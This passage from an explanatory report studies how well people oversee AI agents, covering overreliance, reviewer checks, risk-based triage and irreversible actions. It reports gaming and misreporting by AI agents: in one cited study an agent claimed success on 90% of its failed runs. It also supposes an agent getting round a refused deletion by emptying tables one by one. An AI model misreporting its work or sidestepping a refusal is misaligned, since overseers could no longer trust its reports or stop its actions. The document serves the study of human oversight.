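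Giving people more time for doubtful cases also left less time for the cases where the AI was confident. People who got the extra time without being told why agreed with the AI in 84% of the confident cases, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on the AI's worst predictions made it seem less reliable than it was.

Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for irreversible actions, though. It is

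$$\text{accuracy} = p\,A_r + (1-p)(1-A_w)$$

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and A_r and A_w are the shares of right and wrong AI answers that the reviewer accepts. Say an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are faulty. A reviewer who accepts 98% of the good ones and 50% of the faulty ones lets 50 faults through and refuses 198 requests needlessly. With more time the same reviewer becomes more critical, accepting 97% of the good ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Now 30 faults get through and there are 297 needless refusals. Accuracy has fallen from 97.5% to 96.7%, but the company is better off if one missed fault costs more than about five needless refusals. For a customer database it surely does.

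In the student task, the two kinds of error were equally serious, so the lack of an overall gain was disappointing. For a deletion, the relevant column is the last, which shows little benefit from time alone.

### Hurried people accept more of the AI's mistakes

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how time pressure affects overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. They gave 316 people 20 minutes of logic puzzles that involved using a list of rules to pick a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of the puzzles, a weaker one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle but could take longer.

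Time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the recommendation straight away. (Swaroop and colleagues counted the weaker medicine as a mistake too.) Among people who had to answer before they saw the recommendation and could then change their answer, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, which could be due to chance.

The damage hardly showed in the average scores. People who saw the recommendation first took 41 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, compared with 76 without it, and their accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. Without any AI, accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. With the AI, hurried people avoided most of their own mistakes but accepted more of the AI's. A manager who looked only at the averages might consider the faster reviews worth the small loss in accuracy.

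An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and people kept working fast after the clock was gone. The researchers noticed this only in the results, and designed the larger experiment to avoid it. If the same thing happens at work, an engineer who has clicked through requests all morning may not slow down for the deletion even when the schedule allows it.

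*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with experts. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. Both times they had a time limit for half of the images. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

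Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it. Reliance was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. If a pathologist's own estimate were 20% and the AI's were 40%, the final estimate would be about 30% without the limit and about 31% with it. As in the student experiment, seeing the AI's answer influenced people much more than the time limit did.

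A shift of that size can matter to a patient. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, both the AI and an expert who had been correct alone were wrong. This happened no more often under the time limit, but the errors were larger. Some of these experts might have changed their estimates anyway, and the study had no second session without the AI to measure how many.

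Researchers disagree about whether time pressure reliably makes people depend more on automation. *Offloading Score* (2026), which uses time pressure to validate a new measure of reliance, treats the effect as robust and cites seven studies. Rosbach and colleagues call the earlier findings mixed, because in some experiments people relied on automation less when time was short.

Part of the disagreement may come from which answer people see first. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then had little time to revise. They usually relied on the AI less. Perhaps people keep the answer they already have when time runs out. At a checkpoint, that answer is normally the agent's, because the request arrives with the action already chosen.

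### Making people wait, or answer first

If the order matters, a designer could delay the AI's answer. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tried this in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, using an algorithm that gave advice on simple visual tasks. Park's thesis on these experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports that people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less when it arrived slowly. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's.

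A delay can also change how people feel about an AI without making them check anything. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020), Efendić and colleagues found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. People think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't see a slow prediction as a more careful one. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared chatbots that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to reply and found the highest ratings at about 9 seconds. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reviews this literature and finds two common explanations that predict opposite effects. Park's result is more encouraging because the delay moved people in the right direction for both good and bad advice. A general loss of trust would have made them rely less on both.

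In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three kinds of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people had to wait 30 seconds for its suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another group had no AI.

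When the AI was wrong, people shown an immediate explanation named the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under cognitive forcing and 49% without AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong answers. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work as well as answering first, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

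Across all the meals, however, people did about as well with cognitive forcing (57% correct) as with immediate explanations (56%). By subtraction, they must have done somewhat worse with forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. Rastogi's experiment showed the same trade-off, and here too forcing is better only where missing an error does much more harm than making a needless correction.

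Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because they kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This was a sensible way to get clean data about people who are trying, but a company that wants to prevent rubber stamping needs to know how forcing affects people who make little effort.

Newer studies also find that seeing a wrong answer does harm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made significantly more errors than those who didn't. Expertise helped only a little. Among people who saw the suggestion, tutors erred in 66% of these cases and lay people in about 76%.

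*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric judgments of violence risk, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. They failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Judging violence risk is closer to real professional work than swapping ingredients, so the failure deserves considerable weight.

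*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested these techniques on a task very close to plan approval. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts it wrote from them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify the assumptions behind steps of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

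Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. It did significantly better than the question about changed steps, but not significantly better than no question. In the raw figures, accurate feedback was more common with the assumptions question than in the control group, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower. Because the results depend so heavily on the analysis, adding such questions to every checkpoint would be premature.

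Their interviews with 12 other people are more helpful. Some had gone straight to the draft and hardly looked at the plan. The questions led them back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source documents. The questions may therefore change where people look even if they don't reliably improve the verdict.

### What people do with the extra minutes

In the experiments by Rastogi and Swaroop, people using an AI typically spent 10 to 80 seconds on a decision. Whether 50 minutes would have the same effect depends largely on how the engineer uses them.

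Reading the agent's argument for the deletion may be a poor use of a reviewer's time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer over an AI's predictions when these came with extremely persuasive explanations. A log of reviewing times would have made them look the most diligent, but their decisions were no more accurate. They followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

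Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For the deletion, the agent could supply the name of the backup file and the command that restores it, so the engineer can test the restore on a spare machine. The test takes longer than reading a paragraph about how safe the backup is, but it can prove the agent wrong.

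The engineer could also answer first. Before opening the agent's request, they could write down which programs used the old database and what would have to be true before anyone deleted it, then compare that list with the access logs. None of these studies tested this kind of review, but it would have the engineer form a view before seeing the agent's answer, which in Rastogi's experiment helped far more than extra seconds.

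## When does human review catch real errors?

People can catch rare and subtle errors. Radiologists, many of whom read thousands of scans a year, find small tumours in the X-rays of women who feel well. Yet the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. A fair comparison of such cases needs both the detection rate (the share of faulty steps that a reviewer stops) and the number of needless refusals.

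### Most reviewers check something

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed reviewers closely enough to show where in the process faults get past them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the supplied tests caught in two, and had a fault that the tests missed in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Before submitting the code, they could read it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

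In one job, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code would show the full charge.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of the 71 jobs with a usable result, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

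| Stage reached | Jobs (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the job | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the remaining two faults without a targeted check.)

The participant had checked nothing beyond the required tests in only six of the 43 failures. In 23 of the failures, the checks were too general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. A company that recorded only whether reviewers did any extra checking would have been satisfied with 92% of these reviews.

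Participants who checked a risk specific to the job fixed the fault 65% of the time (26 of 40), compared with 6% for the rest (2 of 31). Skill probably explains part of the gap, because a better programmer is more likely to think of the right test. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

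A reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review worked. In 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. The sixteen participants who caught one hidden fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

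Participants who recognised the fault spent 10.8 minutes on the job, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. This is only weak evidence that giving reviewers more time would help, because the 10.8 minutes include repairing the fault, and the participants, like the chess players, chose how long to spend.

After three jobs, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and their success rate on hidden faults then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were somewhat better aimed and they were better at recognising the faults these revealed. In the first round, 11 of the 15 who had produced revealing evidence recognised the fault, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. However, every participant got this feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which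 is reasonable when four jobs in six are faulty but hard to sustain at work.

The alertness that follows a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. Those 11 jobs came from only six people and varied greatly in difficulty, so this is weak evidence at best.

### A better account of the agent's work

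If reviewers look in the wrong places, a clearer display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser and shows a log of its steps with screenshots.

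In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is rough. The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more useful. They said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread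 a price.

The final study tested a new display that combined the requirements and assumptions with links into the full log. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary log for four and the new display for four. Their accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display, a difference that could easily be chance.

This small gain came from people accepting two correct answers with the new display that they had wrongly rejected with the log, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the log or the new display. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but their average confidence when they missed an error also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

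The display may have contributed to this false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked each requirement by hand but deliberately followed the agent's log, so the display was a tidier version of the log and repeated its mistakes. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, reviewers saw a green tick.

An agent's own report of success is particularly weak evidence. In *CURA* (2026), a study of warning systems for agents that operate a computer, the agent claimed success in 90% of its failed runs and never declared a failure. If such an agent succeeded in 80% of its runs and claimed success in all of those, a claim of success would raise the probability that the work is right from 80% to only about 82% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9)).

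The engineer reviewing the database deletion therefore needs evidence that the agent didn't write. The old database keeps its own log of which programs have connected to it, and the engineer can run the query that compares record counts. A second AI model that reads only the first agent's log would help much less, because it would rely on the same account.

### Avoiding harm without noticing it

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person followed it.

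The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but people's success at stopping such actions didn't improve as much. In the migration, plan approval might therefore prevent some mistakes, but the engineer would still need a checkpoint before the deletion. Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment required judgment, so a request to delete the database should probably look different from the 98 requests before it.

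*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how people can avoid harm without understanding it. The study looked at manipulative web designs, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing. Twenty-two people each did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it continue or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

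People avoided unfavourable preset options 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when overseeing the agent. For trick questions, the figures were 45% and 82%. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but their results table shows that it helped with 10. Avoidance stayed at 100% for four of the others and fell for two. Each of these rates comes from only about 11 people.

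People noticed manipulation less often when they oversaw an agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They still avoided more of it, mainly because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. They faced no penalty for stopping, and Tang and colleagues counted it as avoiding the manipulation.

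This crude rule could be useful for irreversible actions, since an engineer can postpone a deletion by a day without knowing what is wrong with it. But it only works if refusing does little harm and the fault makes the agent behave strangely. Many people regard forced registration as normal, and participants avoided it less often when overseeing an agent (25% of the time) than when acting alone (40%).

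Oversight also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent had chosen. One participant said that after the agent clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones." Similarly, an engineer who only follows the agent's path to the email step could miss the customers who had refused marketing mail.

### Reading the risky scans twice

A much larger trial tested sorting cases by risk in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

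*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also reported interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table's interval cancer counts come from ecancer's report on the trial.

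| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found one cancer for every 181 readings, compared with one for every 419 in the other group. Cancer was rare, at about 6 in every 1,000 women screened. Rare faults are harder to catch, but this trial shows that reviewers can still find them rather than approve everything by default.

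The number of interval cancers in the AI group stayed within the trial's safety margin. There were 82, compared with 93 in the other group, but that difference could be chance. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers wouldn't have surfaced in that time. Finding them early may prevent serious illness later, but some might never have caused harm.

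The same uncertainty affects the headline figure for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but every extra cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not the cancer was dangerous. Interval cancers don't always reflect reviewers' mistakes either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland. They found visible signs of cancer in only 37 cases, and the other 82 had no visible signs that a reader could have missed.

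The design of the Swedish procedure may explain why it worked. The AI system could mark suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading. They could see the overall risk score from the start, and Hernström and colleagues intended it to influence them. Radiologists who know that a scan is in a high-risk group expect to find something and look harder, while knowing that a scan is low-risk should prevent false alarms.

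The radiologists also disagreed with the AI system often. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1.2% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling everyone in this group would have added about 400 recalls, most of them probably false alarms. Just signing off on the AI system's decisions would have been faster, but it would have wasted the knowledge of 16 radiologists, most of whom read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

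The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't show which of these features mattered. A different arrangement also seems to work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists didn't see its results. Scans with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

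MASAI is probably the best evidence for sorting cases by risk before people review them. But a radiologist still read every low-risk scan, whereas under the proposal for agents nobody would look at the 98 routine steps of the migration. A radiologist in doubt can also call a woman back for another test, which costs some money and causes a good deal of worry but doesn't cancel anything. The radiologists also all answered the same question about every image, and biopsies later confirmed or ruled out cancer in many of the women they recalled.

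### The same check with different results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist closely resembles action approval. The surgical team goes through its 19 items at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. After eight hospitals around the world introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany* recounts this result, which Haynes and colleagues published in 2009.

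Urbach and colleagues (2014) then examined what happened when hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists, comparing 109,341 patients before the change with 106,360 after it. Their study is the largest of the 13 in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. If the checklist had cut deaths by as much as it did in the eight hospitals, about 400 patients in the second group would have died instead of about 690, a difference that a study of this size would have easily detected.

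Other results are also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies. In a British study of orthopaedic surgery, deaths went from 1.9% to 1.6%, and in an American study of several types of surgery, they went from 0.9% to 1%. Neither change was significant. In the American study, infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but the other types of surgery showed no clear improvement.

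Part of the disagreement may come from the research methods. The eight-hospital study compared patients before and after the change and had no control group, so other improvements made at the same time could have inflated the effect. Ontario also had fewer deaths to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

How staff used the checklist may matter too. The eight hospitals took part in a project to introduce it, whereas hospitals in Ontario had to report publicly how often they used one. The Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but a ticked form doesn't show that the anaesthetist stopped to listen. *Surgical checklists*, a study of the human side of these lists, is enthusiastic about their benefits but notes that they have sometimes been put into practice poorly.

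Studies that compare hospitals with and without a surgical checklist can't show whether the checklist itself prevents deaths. In an Ethiopian survey, *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist and related postoperative outcomes*, 17% of the facilities that used the checklist reported deaths around surgery, compared with 43% of those that didn't. A well-run hospital is more likely to use a checklist, and also more likely to keep its patients alive for other reasons.

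What a checklist can catch depends on its items. *Effect of Comprehensive Surgical Safety System on Patients' Outcome* found fewer complications with a longer checklist, but no significant fall in deaths. It attributes the benefits partly to practical matters, such as having the patient's scans in the operating theatre and stopping blood thinners in time, which staff can check and act on before the operation. For the database, the engineer can answer yes to "Is there a backup?" from memory, so a better question is "When did somebody last restore the backup, and on which machine?", which is much harder to answer without looking.

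Research on double-checking medicines shows more clearly how a check loses its value. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these. The second nurse checked independently in 36 cases. In 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

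At one hospital, double-checking a medication dose made no detectable difference to the number of errors when the check was required. When it was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps nurses check more seriously when they choose to, although the nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in general.

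An experiment suggests that a second person can help catch errors. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) reports on 43 pairs of nurses who treated a simulated patient and faced two planted errors. With a single check, 54% noticed that they had the wrong vial, and with a double-check all of them did. Only 9% noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight with a single check, compared with 33% with a double-check, and with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance. Nurses can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but they have to redo the calculation to spot a wrong dose, and most pairs missed it even with a double-check.

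A company could easily recreate the hospital's problem by asking a second engineer to countersign the deletion. If the first engineer forwards the agent's request with the words "looks fine to me, can you approve?", the second review adds little to the first. The second engineer would be more useful if given only the access logs and asked whether any program still needs the old database.

### Making a refusal count

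*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an analysis of public documentation on agents, argues that oversight needs clear limits on what the agent may do by itself, a checkpoint where the risk is high, a way to judge the agent's work that doesn't depend on the agent, and the power to stop an action. The paper has no data on how users behave, so the list is theoretical. But the power to stop an action deserves more attention than it usually gets, because without it a reviewer who finds an error can't keep the agent from acting on it.

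The system has to apply a refusal to every other way of deleting the same data. Otherwise the agent could respond to a refusal by emptying the tables one by one. The engineer also needs a way to suggest an alternative, as some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to do when an agent asked for approval. For the deletion, the alternative could be to keep the database locked for another month.

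Getting colleagues to accept false alarms is harder. Radiologists recall healthy women every day without anyone regarding it as a failure, because screening programmes expect some false alarms. With AI support, the trial's radiologists raised a little over two for each cancer they found. An engineer who delayed two harmless deletions for each dangerous one would be doing about as well, but a manager waiting for the migration to finish may object to the delays. A company could agree in advance on an acceptable number of needless refusals, so that the engineer doesn't have to defend each one.

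### Planted errors

People who review agents' work rarely get useful feedback, because a needless refusal becomes obvious within minutes, while a missed fault may not be discovered for months. As a result, they mostly learn from experience to refuse less often.

This may explain why two findings about feedback seem to conflict. In the picture searches that Caruso and colleagues pooled, people who learned after every picture whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report rare targets. Dissanayake's participants, however, improved after feedback. Because targets were rare in the picture searches, most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, while many of Dissanayake's participants learned that they had just missed a fault.

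The Swedish trial may show a similar effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), radiologists with AI support found about 20% more cancers than the control group among the first 80,033 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the system and saw from follow-up tests that it was often right. With so few cancers, the rise from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance.

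A company can give reviewers better feedback by planting errors. Airport security services do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they found them. With agents, the company could occasionally replace the text of a request with a faulty version, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and make sure that nothing runs even if the reviewer approves it.

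Planted errors also let a company measure the detection rate. If a team reviews 1,000 requests a week and two are faulty, it receives ten faulty requests in five weeks, and nobody knows how many it missed. If the company plants 20 errors a week, it has 100 known errors after five weeks. If the team stops 50 of them, its detection rate is about 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Planting errors also raises the share of faulty requests from 0.2% to about 2.2%, so reviewers have more reason to expect an error.

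The result depends a lot on which errors the company plants. In Dissanayake's study, participants fixed the hidden fault in 8% of attempts at the hardest job and 75% at the easiest. A company that plants only blatant errors will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style, so the company has to keep creating new ones, ideally based on faults that agents really made. If managers use the results to punish reviewers, the reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting far too much work.

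Planting errors in live work is less practical for the two irreversible steps. A review of the deletion takes 50 minutes, and a company that does a few migrations a year would never collect enough results to measure how well anyone reviews. It could still rehearse once on a copy of the database, with one program secretly left connected to the old system. If the engineer approves the request after a 50-minute review, the company should first check whether anything in the request would have shown that the program was still connected.

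## Which steps cannot be undone, and can they be identified in advance?

In the migration, anyone can see in advance that a human should decide whether to delete a database or email every customer. The steps in real jobs are harder to classify, because some can be only partly undone, and how hard a step is to undo can change while the agent works.

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harm from agents' use of tools, explains that planning theorists call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. By that definition, the deletion is reversible, because the company could type in 40,000 records from paper files. The effort of undoing an action therefore has to count too, as it does in *Revisable by Design* (2026). How quickly the damage spreads and whether it reaches people outside the project also matter.

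| Step | Undoing it | Time before damage spreads | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the old database's structure | Nothing to undo | None spreads | Nobody |
| Copy a batch of records | Delete the copies and run the step again | Days, until other programs use them | Nobody at first |
| Repair records that failed to load | Easy if the agent saved the earlier values | Days | Customers with wrong records |
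| Connect the order system to the new database | Easy on the first morning, expensive a week later | Hours | Sales staff and customers |
| Delete the old database | Restore a backup, if one works | Until somebody needs the missing data | Everyone who still uses it |
| Email every customer | Impossible, though the company can send a correction | Seconds | Every customer |

Connecting the order system to the new database gets harder to undo over time. On the first morning, an engineer can disconnect it by changing one setting. After a week, the new database holds a week of orders that the old one lacks, and somebody has to copy them back by hand. With a good backup, the deletion may by then be easier to undo than the connection, which was among the 98 routine steps.

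*Revisable by Design* gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the agent's tools, so a company can know it before the work starts. It is a useful first estimate, but it can't account for a step that gets harder to undo every day.

People also disagree about how to classify the tools. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Their draft ratings differed from the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two, or about a quarter. A reviewer with AI help approved 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched the draft. One reviewer can't settle which ratings are right, but a company that copies someone else's list of irreversible actions will probably need to correct it.

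Even an imperfect classification can be useful. Waghmare and Sufi tested theirs on recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. Their guard would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. It added only nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs. (With 29 cases, a perfect score is still compatible with missing about one attack in ten.)

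### How rare irreversible actions are

The best estimate of how often agents do something irreversible comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer.

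This is encouraging for the proposal, since people could review 0.8% of actions far more carefully than all of them. But many jobs could still include an irreversible step. If each step had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-step jobs would contain at least one. These steps probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the actual share of jobs lower.

The 0.8% figure may also be too low for other uses of agents. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files. Anthropic couldn't always tell a real action from a test. It also judged each call on its own, so it couldn't see how several calls combined, and a step that only became irreversible a week later would have looked harmless.

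About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

Agents sometimes stop without being told to. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of the time to get approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, so these pauses can't replace a checkpoint before the deletion.

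### When the agent should ask

The usual rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has the agent ask a person about irreversible actions, costs above a budget and steps where its chance of success is too low. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives what "too low" should mean. Suppose that asking costs $c_\ell$ in human time, a wrong action costs $c_w$, and the agent is right with probability p. Going ahead then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $c_w$, so the agent should ask whenever this exceeds $c_\ell$, or

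$$p < \tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If asking about a batch of records costs $2 and redoing a faulty batch costs $20, the agent should be at least 90% sure the batch is right before it proceeds without asking. If reviewing a deletion costs $100 and a wrong deletion costs $1 million, the agent should be at least 99.99% sure.

No agent can estimate its chances that precisely. An agent that is right 99% of the time but overestimates its accuracy by one percentage point would go ahead with the deletion, saving a $100 review at an expected cost of $10,000. The rule therefore lists irreversible actions separately, and the agent asks before taking any of them, however confident it is.

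The formula also assumes that the reviewer always catches the fault. If reviewers catch only a share d of faults, the threshold becomes 1 − $c_\ell$/(d$c_w$). At the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold falls from 90% to about 26% for the batch, but only to 99.93% for the deletion. Poor reviewing is therefore a good reason to stop asking about batches, but not about deletions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's confidence can be used to identify the cases that people should decide. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right. When the questions it was unsure about were left to people, overall accuracy rose to only 69.3%.

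Part of the trouble was that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect sorting of questions between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. Sorting by the AI's confidence achieved less than a twentieth of the gain possible with perfect sorting, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is getting the right cases to people and helping them catch the AI's mistakes.

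Experts reviewing their own company's data would surely know more than strangers answering exam questions, and newer models' confidence may match their accuracy more closely. Still, a company would be unwise to use the agent's confidence alone to decide which steps a person reviews.

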